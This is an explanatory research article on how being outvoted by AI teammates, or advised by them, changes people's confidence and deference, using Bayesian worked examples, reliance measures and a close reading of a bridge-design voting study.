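# How AI teammates' votes and feedback affect human confidence and deference in human-AI teams

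## What does it mean for an AI to vote on a team, and how are confidence and deference measured?

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and at least one AI system working towards a common goal, where the AI has some freedom to decide, adapt or communicate without waiting for a command. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) use roughly this definition in their review, *AI-teaming*, and caution that many of the AI "team members" in experiments amount to tools. An AI with a vote can more reasonably be called a teammate, because the team may do what the AI chose even though the person opposed it.

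When an AI votes on a team, the people on it learn how each vote went, and often how the decision turned out. Either can change how much they trust their own judgement, and so how readily they defer next time. Researchers have seldom studied this directly. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 empirical studies of human-AI teams and found that these studies most often examined performance, followed by trust, explainability, decision-making and team processes. People's confidence in themselves is not among those five. Few experiments have given an AI a vote, so most of the relevant evidence comes from studies in which an AI gives advice. The methods for measuring confidence come largely from psychology experiments with no AI in them.

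### One round of a voting team

Suppose that Dana, an engineering student, and two AI programs, Alpha and Beta, are trying to raise the strength-to-weight ratio of a small truss bridge (a frame of connected bars). Dana proposes thickening a diagonal bar, Alpha proposes adding a bar, and Beta proposes moving a joint. All three proposals appear on the screen, and each member casts one vote. Dana votes for her own. Alpha and Beta both vote for the extra bar, which wins by two to one, and the software builds it. The screen then shows that the ratio has fallen. Dana rates her confidence, and the next round begins. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a bridge-design experiment of this kind, which Psychology Today's *When AI Overrules You* (2025) describes for general readers.

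Dana gives her rating after seeing the votes and the outcome. She knows from the votes that two teammates, Alpha and Beta, preferred another option. How much that should trouble her depends on how often they are right and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

The outcome is the result of the option the team carried out. If the ratio falls, Dana can tell that the extra bar was a poor choice, but not whether the thicker diagonal would have done better. An outcome is advantageous when the team's choice turned out better than the person's own choice would have, and disadvantageous when it turned out worse. A result can therefore look good and still be disadvantageous. For example, if the extra bar raised the ratio by 2% but the thicker diagonal would have raised it by 5%, the team did worse by overruling Dana, and she would only know this if the experimenters displayed both figures.

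Some experiments add an explicit evaluation of the person, such as a message that Dana's proposal was the worst of the three, or that she has been right in 11 rounds out of 20. Dana received no such evaluation. If her confidence falls after this round, the cause may be the votes, the bad result, or both. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to arrange many rounds in which Dana sometimes loses the vote but the result is good, and sometimes wins it but the result is bad.

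### Voting and advice

In a voting arrangement, each member, human or AI, has a vote and the majority decides. In an advice arrangement, the AI recommends and the person decides. Almost all research on how people use AI judgements studies the advice arrangement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) examined 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should have. In 20 of them, the person answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final answer, a sequence psychologists call a judge-advisor system. In a typical version, from *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), participants read a short profile, predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction with a brief explanation, and made and rated their prediction again.

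Under this arrangement, the AI's answer becomes the decision only if the person adopts it. Any change between the first and final answers is the person's own, and researchers can count it. Under a vote, the team can adopt the AIs' answer while the person still thinks it is wrong, as happened when Dana was outvoted. Anyone who looked only at what the team built might mistake that result for deference on her part.

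The two arrangements also differ in what the person can learn. Someone who rejects an AI's advice sees how their own choice turns out, while Dana, who lost the vote, sees the result of an option she opposed.

Hu and colleagues contrast equal voting rights with the more common treatment of AI as a "second opinion system", and *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) lists adviser, peer collaborator and decision-maker as possible roles for an AI. On a team of two AIs and one person, the AIs hold a majority whenever they vote alike, so Dana's vote can't change the result in those cases, even though one vote each sounds like the role of a peer.

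### What "confidence" refers to

Dana's rating at the end of the round could refer to several things. Self-confidence is a person's estimate of their own ability at a task, across many decisions. Dana might estimate that she proposes the best change in 12 rounds out of 20. Decision confidence is how sure she is that one particular answer is right, for example 80% sure about the thicker diagonal. The two can differ, since someone who thinks she is a weak designer may still be sure about one easy bridge. Confidence in the AI is her estimate of how often the AI is right, say 14 rounds out of 20 for Alpha. Trust is broader. It usually means a general attitude towards a system, and researchers tend to measure it with questionnaires.

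Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, studied how decision confidence, which they call "local", is connected to self-confidence, which they call "global". Their experiments did not involve AI. In one, 29 people judged which of two boxes held more dots, in blocks that mixed two tasks. After each block they chose the task on which they thought they had done better, knowing that their score on it would set their bonus. They also rated their ability at each task on a continuous scale. In 72% of blocks they gave the higher rating to the task they had chosen. This agreement is reassuring about the ratings, because participants had a financial incentive to choose accurately.

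Papers on AI advice often use "self-confidence" for both ideas. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked participants for it case by case, so their "self-confidence" is decision confidence.

The form of the question also affects what a confidence rating can show. Tsuchiya and Baba used a seven-point scale from 0 ("not at all confident") to 6 ("very confident"). Such a scale can show whether confidence rose or fell, but researchers can't check a 4 against the facts. Ma and colleagues had participants move a slider between 50% and 100%. On a question with two possible answers, 50% is a guess, and the instructions noted that anyone less sure than that might want to switch their prediction. (With three proposals to choose from, as in Dana's round, a guess would be right about 33% of the time.) He and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, instead asked participants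 how many of the previous six questions they had answered correctly, counting the answers they gave after seeing the AI's advice. That estimate covers what the person and the AI achieved together, so it is a doubtful guide to what people thought of their own ability.

Percentages and counts make it possible to measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If Dana says "80%" about 50 proposals and 40 of them prove to be the best available, she is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 do, she is overconfident. Ma and colleagues summarise calibration with the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps:

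ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. Suppose Dana gives ten answers at 60% confidence and ten at 90%, and gets seven right in each group. The gaps are 10 and 20 percentage points, so the error is 15 points. A simpler measure subtracts overall accuracy from average confidence. For Dana that is 75% minus 70%, or only 5 points, because her underconfidence in the first group partly cancels her overconfidence in the second.

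The simpler measure does show whether people are overconfident or underconfident. *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning*, a study without AI, applied it to 18 people who learned by trial and error which options paid off. When they played for gains and saw only the result of the option they chose, they were overconfident by 14 points. When they also saw what the other option would have paid, they were overconfident by 2.5 points. Dana is in a similar position to the less informed players, except that the result she never sees is the one for her own proposal.

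### Ratings after an outcome

The timing of a confidence rating affects what it means. In *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave 100 people 30 chess puzzles each. For every puzzle, participants chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion, made a final move and received feedback on it. They rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI right after this feedback, so a low self-confidence rating might mean that a participant had decided they were worse at chess than they had thought, or that they were annoyed.

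Experiments without AI give some reason to worry about this. *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence* (Katyal, Huys and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which inducing a bad mood lowered decision confidence and inducing a good one raised it. *Robust valence-induced biases on motor response and confidence in human reinforcement learning* reports results from six versions of a learning experiment, with 108 participants in all. Participants were less confident when trying to avoid losses than when pursuing gains, although they performed about equally well.

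Katyal and colleagues' own experiments are harder to interpret this way. An on-screen "auditor" checked some of the participants' answers, and the researchers rigged the checks to fall mostly on correct answers in some blocks and mostly on wrong ones in others. People's estimates of their own performance rose and fell accordingly, while their accuracy stayed the same. Mood could explain this, but participants who took the checks for a fair sample would also have had good reason to revise their estimates in the same direction. A single rating after an outcome cannot distinguish between these explanations. Asking for a percentage before the result appears, and again some rounds later, would at least give researchers something to compare that rating with.

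### Measuring deference and reliance

Deference means giving up one's own answer for another's, or handing over the decision. It can be wise if the other party is usually right. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, which Ma and colleagues measure as the share of wrong AI recommendations after which the person's final answer was also wrong. Underreliance is rejecting the AI when it is right, which they measure as the share of correct recommendations after which the person's final answer was wrong.

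Raees and Papangelis point to a weakness in measures of this type. A person who had the wrong answer from the start, and then saw an AI give the same wrong answer, counts as overreliant even though the advice changed nothing. Many researchers therefore look only at cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. Three measures do this:

- The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer.
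- The share of correct advice adopted takes the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, and counts how often the person ended up with the right answer. Its technical name is relative AI reliance, or RAIR.
- The share of correct own answers kept takes the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, and counts how often the person held on. Its technical name is relative self-reliance, or RSR.

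Schemmer and colleagues introduced the last two measures in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the counts used to calculate them. In an invented example that illustrates all three, a person and an AI disagree on 20 questions, each with two possible answers, so exactly one of them is right each time.

| | Person switches | Person keeps own answer | Total |
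|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| AI wrong, person right | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The person switched in 12 of 20 cases, a switch fraction of 60%. They adopted correct advice in 9 of 12 cases (75%) and kept a correct answer in 5 of 8 (62.5%). The three cases in the top row where the person kept their own answer are underreliance, and the three in the row below where they switched are overreliance. Of the 20 final answers, 14 are right.

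Another person might also switch 12 times, but in 6 of the 12 cases where the AI is right and 6 of the 8 where it is wrong. The switch fraction is still 60%, but the share of correct advice adopted drops to 50%, the share of correct own answers kept drops to 25%, and only 8 final answers are right. Following the AI every time would have given 12 right answers.

Chance provides a useful benchmark. A person who switched at random in 60% of disagreements would, on average, adopt 60% of correct advice and keep 40% of correct answers, and the two shares add up to 100% whatever the rate of switching. A sum above 100% means that the person can tell good advice from bad to some degree. The first person above scores 137.5% and the other 75%. Tsuchiya and Baba's results for participants with a single AI adviser, which was right 70% of the time, look sobering in this light:

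| Prediction task | Switch fraction | Correct advice adopted | Correct own answers kept | Sum of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 59% | 49% | 108% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 36% | 73% | 109% |
| Dating | 43% | 42% | 56% | 98% |

These are averages over participants, so the calculations are rough. Still, people deferred much more often on the income task than on the reoffending task, and were hardly better at choosing when to defer on one than on the other.

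These measures all come from advice studies and need some care when applied to a vote. The natural approach is to treat Dana's proposal as her first answer and her vote as her final one. The team's final choice does not affect the measure. If Alpha and Beta outvoted her in 20 straight rounds and she voted for her own proposal each time, her switch fraction would be zero. The AI's answer is harder to define. In their trials with several AI advisers, Tsuchiya and Baba counted a person as relying on the AIs when the person followed the majority of them, but Alpha and Beta proposed different changes, and there was no majority to follow until the votes were in. Bridge designs are also not simply right or wrong, so the nearest equivalent of correct advice is a proposal that would have done better than Dana's. The experimenters may know whether a proposal meets that standard, but Dana may not. If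 she votes for Alpha's proposal instead of her own in the next round, that counts as a switch, but it is overreliance only if her own proposal was better.

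## How much should losing a vote, or seeing its result, change a person's confidence?

Losing a vote gives a person a reason to doubt their answer, so some fall in confidence is sensible. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives how far confidence should fall and is the benchmark for judging later findings. The percentages that follow for Dana's team come from applying the rule to an invented example, not from an experiment. The measurements compared with them come from tests of AI models with no people involved, studies of AI advice, and experiments on belief without AI. Only one finding, by Hu and colleagues, comes from a voting team.

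### After the vote

Suppose that Dana, Alpha and Beta must say which of two finished bridges is stronger. Each is right in 70% of rounds, and their errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

Suppose Dana and her two AI teammates are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. In 1,000 rounds, Dana is right 700 times. Both AIs are wrong in 9% of rounds (0.3 × 0.3) and both are right in 49% (0.7 × 0.7). Dana is therefore outvoted in 63 rounds when she is right (9% of 700) and in 147 when she is wrong (49% of 300). She is right in 63 of the 210 votes she loses, or 30%, so losing a vote should lower her confidence in her decision from 70% to 30%. Both AIs agree with her in 343 rounds when she is right and 27 when she is wrong, so their agreement should raise her confidence to about 93%. If the AIs split, their votes cancel and her confidence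 should stay at 70%.

Dana starts with odds of 7 to 3 in favour of her answer. If the AIs are right 70% of the time, each vote against her multiplies those odds by 3/7, and each vote for her multiplies them by 7/3. If the AIs guess at random, losing the vote should not change her confidence. If they are right only 40% of the time, a vote against her is evidence in her favour, and two such votes should raise her confidence to 84%.

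Dana should start from her confidence in the answer at hand, which may differ from her average. If she is well calibrated and 90% sure of an answer, two opposing votes should lower her confidence to about 62%, so she would still have good reason to prefer her own choice after losing the vote.

All this assumes that Dana and the AIs err independently. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined a method that makes the same assumption and uses Bayes' rule to combine a person's answer with an AI's. They proved that the assumption fails as the AI approaches the best possible predictor, and that the combined probabilities become increasingly miscalibrated. The assumption can also fail simply because people and AIs find the same cases hard. Suppose half the pairs of bridges are easy, with everyone right 90% of the time, and half are so hard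 that everyone guesses. Average accuracy is still 70%, but most of Dana's lost votes come from the hard pairs, where the votes carry no information, so her confidence should fall only to 39%.

### When the AIs make the same mistakes

Alpha and Beta may also make the same mistakes. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone can easily set up several AI agents on the same source of data, and that when they do, the number of agents that agree has no bearing on their accuracy. If Beta is a copy of Alpha, their two votes give no more information than one. Dana then loses the vote in 420 of 1,000 rounds and is right in 210 of those, so her confidence should fall to 50% when she loses. When the copies agree with her, it should rise to about 84%.

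Real AI systems lie somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models are wrong together:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. For Alpha and Beta, each with a 30% error rate, the formula gives 0.09 + 0.21ρ, which is 9% when their errors are independent (ρ = 0) and 30% when they always err together (ρ = 1).

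*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives a realistic value of ρ for AI models about as accurate as Dana's teammates. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each was right about 68% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The table adds this correlation to the cases above.

| How the AIs err | Dana's confidence after both oppose her | After both agree with her |
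|---|---|---|
| Independently | 30% | 93% |
| With a correlation of 0.39 | 41% | 89% |
| As copies | 50% | 84% |
| By guessing at random | 70% | 70% |

Kohli also estimated how many independent votes a panel is equivalent to by dividing the number of models by 1 + (number − 1) × average correlation. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and by the same formula two of them would be equivalent to about 1.4. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous, so anyone who treated the models' agreement as near-certainty would have been badly overconfident.

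Buying the two AIs from different developers helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues estimated correctness from the internal activity of 15 models and found an average error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. Dana's confidence would therefore fall to 41% with two AIs from the same family and to 38% with two from different families. There is also little reason to expect better models to solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

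Kim and colleagues' results matter most when there are several ways to be wrong. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Suppose Dana's team faces a question with four options, everyone is still right 70% of the time, and both AIs choose the same option, which differs from hers. If errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, her confidence should drop to 12%, because two mistaken AIs would agree only a third of the time. If mistaken AIs agree 60% of the time, her confidence should drop to 19%.

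### One answer and overall ability

A lost vote that cuts Dana's decision confidence by 40 points should barely change her self-confidence. Suppose she thinks her accuracy at judging bridges is equally likely to be 80% or 60%, so she expects to be right 70% of the time. If she learns that one of her answers was correct, the chance that her accuracy is 80% rises from 1/2 to 4/7, because correct answers from people with 80% and 60% accuracy occur in a ratio of 4 to 3. Her expected accuracy rises to 71.4%. If she learns that the answer was wrong, the ratio is 1 to 2, because people with 80% accuracy are wrong half as often. The chance that her accuracy is 80% then falls to 1/3, and her expected accuracy falls to 66.7%.

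She learns less than that from the vote alone, because she still doesn't know whether she was right. Losing to two independent AIs should lower her self-confidence from 70% to 68.1%, and winning both over should raise it to 71.1%. The changes are small because one round is weak evidence of how well she does over many.

Unequal changes in confidence after good and bad news do not by themselves show bias. Dana followed Bayes' rule exactly, and her confidence fell 3.3 points after an error but rose only 1.4 points after a correct answer. She expected to be right, so an error surprised her more and gave her more information. She is right in 70% of rounds, so the small rises and large falls balance over many rounds. On a task where her accuracy might be 40% or 20%, a correct answer should move her confidence more than an error.

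Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, write the rule in a form that makes any inequality easy to spot. A person starts with a probability of being the more able of two types, expressed as the logarithm of the odds. Each piece of news then adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

new log-odds = old log-odds + (number of good signals) × ln(p/q) + (number of bad signals) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

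Here p is the chance that an able person receives a good signal, and q is the chance that a less able person does. For Dana, p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, so a correct answer adds 0.29 and a wrong one subtracts 0.69.

In their own experiment, which did not involve AI, Mobius and colleagues made good and bad news equally informative. They gave 656 students an IQ test and then told each one, four times, whether they had scored in the top half. Each message had a 75% chance of being true, so a good message and a bad one should cancel out. But the two can move confidence by different numbers of percentage points. A student who begins 70% sure of being in the top half should go up to 87.5% after a good message and down to about 44% after a bad one.

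The same caution applies to beliefs about risk. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, asked 27 people to estimate their chances of suffering misfortunes such as cancer or car theft, showed them an average rate, and asked again. The researchers calculated that people following Bayes' rule would have changed their estimates by 11.0 points after good news and 12.0 after bad, so equal changes would have been slightly optimistic.

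### After the outcome

When there are only two options, the outcome settles whether Dana was right. If she was outvoted, she was wrong if the team's bridge proves stronger and right if it proves weaker. Her self-confidence should go to 66.7% if she was wrong or 71.4% if she was right. It shouldn't depend on whether she lost to two excellent AIs or two useless ones, because once she knows the outcome, the votes are no further evidence about her answer. The votes still matter for her confidence in the AIs, since a failed team choice means that Alpha and Beta were both wrong.

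Self-confidence can therefore reasonably rise after a lost vote. Dana's should fall to 68.1% when the AIs outvote her, then rise to 71.4% when their choice proves wrong, which is higher than where she began. After three such rounds in a row, it should reach about 74%. Losing a vote and then being proved right is common with weak AIs. If Alpha and Beta guess, the result will prove Dana right in 70% of the votes she loses, compared with 30% if they are as accurate as she is. An observer might mistake her growing self-confidence for wounded pride, even though the results justify it.

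When the AIs are guessing, this defence does not justify an average rise in confidence among people who began with accurate views of themselves, because the frequent small rises and rarer large falls should cancel out. An average rise would be justified if the AIs were worse than chance, or if people had underrated themselves at the start.

Outcomes are often less decisive than this. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, a review of research without AI, note that outcomes also depend on things the decision-maker can't control, which is why decision theorists prefer to judge a decision by how the person made it. They add that people find this distinction strongly counterintuitive. When an outcome is noisy, the votes should still affect a person's confidence after she sees it. Suppose the test of the two bridges gives the wrong winner a quarter of the time. If independent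 AIs outvote Dana and the team's bridge then loses the test, she should be only 56% sure that she was right, compared with 87.5% without the votes.

### The proposal nobody tried

With more than two options, the failure of the team's choice no longer proves Dana right, because both she and the AIs may have been wrong. Suppose exactly one option is correct, everyone is right 70% of the time, and wrong answers are spread evenly across the other options. If Dana loses the vote and the team's choice fails, she can be certain she was right when there were two options, but should be only 78% sure with four and 72% sure with ten. As the number of options grows, her confidence should move closer to its original 70%, because the failure does little more than cancel the effect of the votes.

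Bridge design is even harder. In the round with the extra bar, for example, Dana can learn little from the result about her own proposal unless the screen also shows how that proposal would have done.

Einhorn and Hogarth describe the same difficulty in hiring. An employer sees how the chosen applicants perform, but not how the rejected ones would have. If most applicants would do well, even an employer who cannot judge applicants will see mostly successes. Einhorn and Hogarth report that, in their formal model of such tasks, people could become and remain overconfident in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions.

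Voting can also lead a person to overestimate her own accuracy. The team tries Dana's choice only when at least one AI agrees with her, and she is more likely to be right in those rounds. In the two-option example with independent AIs, her choice wins 790 votes in 1,000 and is right in 637 of them. If she judged herself only by those rounds, she would estimate her accuracy at 81%, when it is really 70%. With two options, she can avoid this error by also counting the rounds she lost, but in bridge design she would need to see results for proposals that nobody built.

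Missing results need not mislead people, however. *Constructivist Coding*, an experimental study without AI, found that selective and biased feedback did not impair people's later performance. Participants seemed to reconstruct their experience from general knowledge of the task, not just from the outcomes they had observed. An engineering student who understands trusses may well be able to estimate what her diagonal would have done, but she would be relying on the same judgement that the vote called into question.

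### Telling learning from bias

To call Dana's reaction biased, a researcher has to know what she could have worked out from the information she had. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that an experiment must give participants the information an ideal reasoner would need to find the best response. They examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that reported flaws in people's judgement, and only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

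A study of a team like Dana's can easily leave out information needed to judge participants' answers. Suppose the researchers tell participants that each AI is right 70% of the time, but not how often both are wrong together. After losing a vote, a participant who assumes the AIs err independently should report 30% confidence, and one who assumes they are copies of each other should report 50%. The researchers therefore have no grounds for calling a participant who reports 45% stubborn. Participants can learn from feedback how often the AIs are wrong together, but as Hullman and colleagues note, people learn little from a single trial, so such a study needs many rounds.

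Participants should also state their confidence in the decision before they see the votes, after they see them and after they see the outcome, and answer separate questions about their confidence in themselves and in each AI. The researchers should record every proposal, every vote and exactly what the screen showed, including whether it showed how the participant's own proposal would have turned out. They can then use Bayes' rule to calculate how each person should have updated in each round and compare that with what the person did.

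Even a clear departure from Bayes' rule may come from mistakes with probabilities rather than a wish to protect one's self-image. To test this, Mobius and colleagues also had students judge a "robot's" performance instead of their own. When judging themselves, students gave good news too much weight relative to bad and changed their beliefs too little overall. Their judgements of the robot came much closer to Bayes' rule, which suggests that the personal stakes caused much of the distortion. A voting study could make the same comparison by having some participants watch another person lose to the AIs and estimate that person's ability.

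Researchers might also compare people who see outcomes with people who don't, but withholding outcomes can itself lower self-confidence. In Rouault and colleagues' dot-judging experiment, which didn't involve AI, people were equally accurate with and without feedback but rated their performance lower without it. When asked which of two tasks they had done better on, they even tended to choose a hard task with feedback over an easy one without it. If people who see outcomes are more self-confident, part of the difference may therefore come from having any feedback at all.

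Research on AI advice does little to answer this question. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. Only 10 included a condition in which participants learned the outcomes, only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time, and none varied whether participants received outcome feedback.

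Hu and colleagues report that, in a voting team, changes in people's self-confidence did not consistently match whether the team's choice was better or worse than their own. This is hard to interpret without knowing whether participants could see how their own proposals would have performed. If they could, it looks like a failure to learn, but otherwise they had no way to base their self-confidence on that comparison.

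## What happens to people's confidence when AI teammates outvote them?

The most direct evidence comes from *How Being Outvoted by AI Teammates Impacts Human-AI Collaboration* (Hu et al., 2024), in which engineering students worked with two AI teammates that had equal votes. The students' self-confidence did not follow the quality of the team's choice. The reason is hard to establish, and most of the evidence that helps explain it comes from studies of AI advice.

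### The bridge-design experiment

In the study, 175 undergraduates each worked through 30 rounds with two AI teammates, Alex and Taylor. Each round posed a new design problem and, according to Psychology Today, ran much like Dana's: all three members proposed a change and voted, the team made the winning change, and the screen showed whether it helped or hurt the bridge.

Two of the researchers, Leah Chong and Jonathan Cagan, had already used a truss task to study AI advice. *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence* (Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2022) describes the task in more detail. Each problem showed a different truss with three supporting joints and forces acting on two others. The student had to pick the one change that would most improve the truss's strength-to-weight ratio. A helpful change earned 5 points and a harmful one lost 5. After each problem, the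 student answered "How good are you at designing trusses?" on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good", then rated the AI the same way.

The task is difficult. Students' unaided choices averaged about −35 points over 20 problems, on a scale from −100 to 100, so only about a third of their changes helped. If the students in the voting experiment were similar, losing a vote often prevented a harmful change to the bridge.

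Hu and colleagues controlled both the AIs' votes and the quality of their work. Alex and Taylor outvoted the student in some rounds and agreed with the student in others. Some of the AIs performed well, while others were frequently wrong. The researchers could therefore observe students losing votes to both good and bad AIs without waiting for enough such rounds to occur by chance.

### How self-confidence changed

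Hu and colleagues found that changes in students' self-confidence were "not consistent" with whether the team's choice was better or worse than the student's own. Self-confidence may have barely moved, risen in both cases, or followed something else, such as whether the bridge improved.

According to a summary of the Psychology Today article about the experiment, self-confidence rose when poorly performing AIs outvoted people, "creating dangerous blind spots". Hu and colleagues mention no such rise in their abstract, so the summary is the only source for this claim. Kargarnovin and colleagues write in their review that being outvoted by AIs can shift people's confidence and emotions depending on outcomes. This can be reconciled with the abstract if students responded to the result on the screen, so that their self-confidence depended on how the bridge did and not on how their own proposal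 would have done.

Any rise or fall in confidence also needs to be compared with a baseline. In Chong and colleagues' advice study, average self-confidence fell over 20 problems whether the AI was good or bad. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral, it fell from 0.49 to 0.43 with an AI that was right 80% of the time and from 0.47 to 0.39 with one that was right 20% of the time. A hard task may lower people's confidence by itself. If that happened in the voting experiment, a small fall after a lost vote might have nothing to do with the vote, and a rise would be more notable than its size suggests. The rounds in which Alex and Taylor agreed with the student are a natural baseline.

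### Could students tell whether their own idea was better?

The simplest explanation for the mismatch is that students lacked the information they needed. According to Psychology Today, they saw only whether the team's choice had worked.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a student's proposals help the bridge a third of the time, as in the advice study. When strong AIs outvote her, the change they choose helps 80% of the time, and when weak AIs outvote her, it helps 20% of the time. Suppose also that the success of one proposal says nothing about the success of another. The votes she loses then divide up as follows:

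| Team's change | Her own change would have | Outcome for her | Strong AIs | Weak AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | Harmed | Advantageous | 53% | 13% |
| Helped | Helped | No clear difference | 27% | 7% |
| Harmed | Harmed | No clear difference | 13% | 53% |
| Harmed | Helped | Disadvantageous | 7% | 27% |

Her own proposal would have helped in a third of cases after a bad result and in a third after a good one, so she can learn nothing about it from the screen. Even a perfect reasoner in her position would have self-confidence unrelated to the comparison that interested the researchers.

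The real task was probably a little more informative than this. Some trusses are harder to improve than others, so a failed change is some evidence that her own would have failed too. But Hu and colleagues may have compared the exact strength-to-weight ratios. One proposal would then nearly always beat the other, and a student who saw only "good" or "bad" would be even less able to tell which was better.

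Another difficulty is that the researchers controlled the votes. If the AIs opposed the student in certain rounds whatever she proposed, her proposals would be just as good in the rounds she lost as in the others, and losing would not be evidence against them. She would have had no way of knowing this, so it would have been sensible for her to lower her confidence after a loss.

### Did they draw the wrong lesson?

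Students may still have learned something false, such as that the team's failures were their own fault. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, a page about research on AI in engineering design and decision-making, reports that people often blame themselves for an AI's poor performance, which affects their self-confidence. If students did this when they lost a vote, weak AIs should have lowered their self-confidence, since weak AIs cause more failures. But the summary of the Psychology Today article describes a rise, so either the summary is wrong or self-blame was not the main influence on students in those rounds.

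A different mistake would fit the summary better. A student who loses a vote and then sees the bridge get worse may think she was right. In the example above, 80% of the votes she loses to weak AIs end badly, but her own proposal would have helped in only a third of those cases. If she counted every failure as proof of her own skill, her self-confidence would rise for mostly false reasons.

Students may also have learned, correctly, that the AIs were weak. Kargarnovin and colleagues write that people in such teams may quickly discount low-performing advisers. If students did so, they would have good reason to keep their self-confidence steady after the AIs outvoted them, but this alone would not be a reason to raise it.

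A rise in students' self-ratings could look like overconfidence because of how the question was worded. A student asked "How good are you at designing trusses?" may compare herself with her teammates, since the question gives no standard. If those teammates are two AIs that keep damaging the bridge, she might fairly call herself "good" when she is right a third of the time. Her rating could go up even though she still expects the same number of her proposals to work. If Hu and colleagues asked a similar question, a higher rating would not show that students had become overconfident. Asking students how many of their last ten proposals would have helped the bridge would avoid this problem.

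The missing information is enough to explain the mismatch that Hu and colleagues report. If people did become more self-confident after weak AIs outvoted them, that would need a further explanation. Two plausible ones are that people wrongly felt vindicated and that they compared themselves with bad teammates. It would be premature to call the rise in confidence a dangerous blind spot without knowing which was responsible.

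Hu and colleagues offer their data on request. If the records include the quality of every proposal, another researcher could sort the lost votes into the four rows of the table, which might help to test the false vindication explanation. False vindication predicts that self-confidence rises in both rows where the team's change did harm, including the row where the student's own change would also have done harm. A new experiment could also show half the participants what their own proposals would have done. If self-confidence in that group followed the comparison between their proposals and the team's changes, missing information probably caused the original mismatch.

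*As Confidence Aligns* asked participants to rate their confidence while working alone, then with an AI, then alone again. A study of voting teams could usefully time its ratings the same way. If a rise in students' confidence disappeared once the weak AIs had gone, that would suggest the students had been comparing themselves with their teammates, whereas a lasting rise would look more like a changed belief about their own ability.

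### Emotional reactions

Hu and colleagues also found that students showed no strong negative emotional reaction when the AIs outvoted them and the outcome was advantageous. The summary of the Psychology Today article omits the condition about the outcome, leaving the broader claim that people were emotionally neutral when AI teammates outvoted them. The condition matters because someone who loses a vote and then sees the bridge improve has little to be upset about. The finding does not cover rounds in which the AIs overrule a good proposal and make the bridge worse, which would be a harder test of people's tolerance.

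The same summary contrasts this neutrality with the conflict typical of human-only teams. Psychology Today cites separate studies, with different tasks, in which conflict within human teams led to negative emotions. The design that Hu and colleagues describe varied the AIs' votes and quality, but both teammates were always AIs. Students might have been just as calm if two classmates had outvoted them and turned out to be right.

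There is some reason to expect people to react differently to AI teammates than to human ones. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants made moral decisions, and some later described the experience. One who had faced other people recalled "a sense of pressure, of tension". Participants who had faced an AI gave it little authority, and one asked, "what is AI going to do to me?" These remarks come from a few people, who could keep their own answers whatever the AI said, whereas two AIs in a voting team can overrule a person.

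*Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, another study of advice, distinguishes informational influence, which comes from what others' opinions reveal about the right answer, from normative influence, which comes from the wish to fit in. As the evidence for one diagnosis grew stronger, participants chose it more often and became more confident, whether the advice came from people or AIs. They still weighed human and AI advice differently, even though the researchers presented both as equally valid. The researchers had expected human teams to exert more normative influence, but they acknowledge that participants may have thought the human advice was more accurate.

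If this carries over to votes, being outvoted by two AIs could be less unpleasant than being outvoted by two people but still give a person as much reason for doubt. Someone who reacted calmly could therefore still have lost confidence.

### The effect of one weak AI

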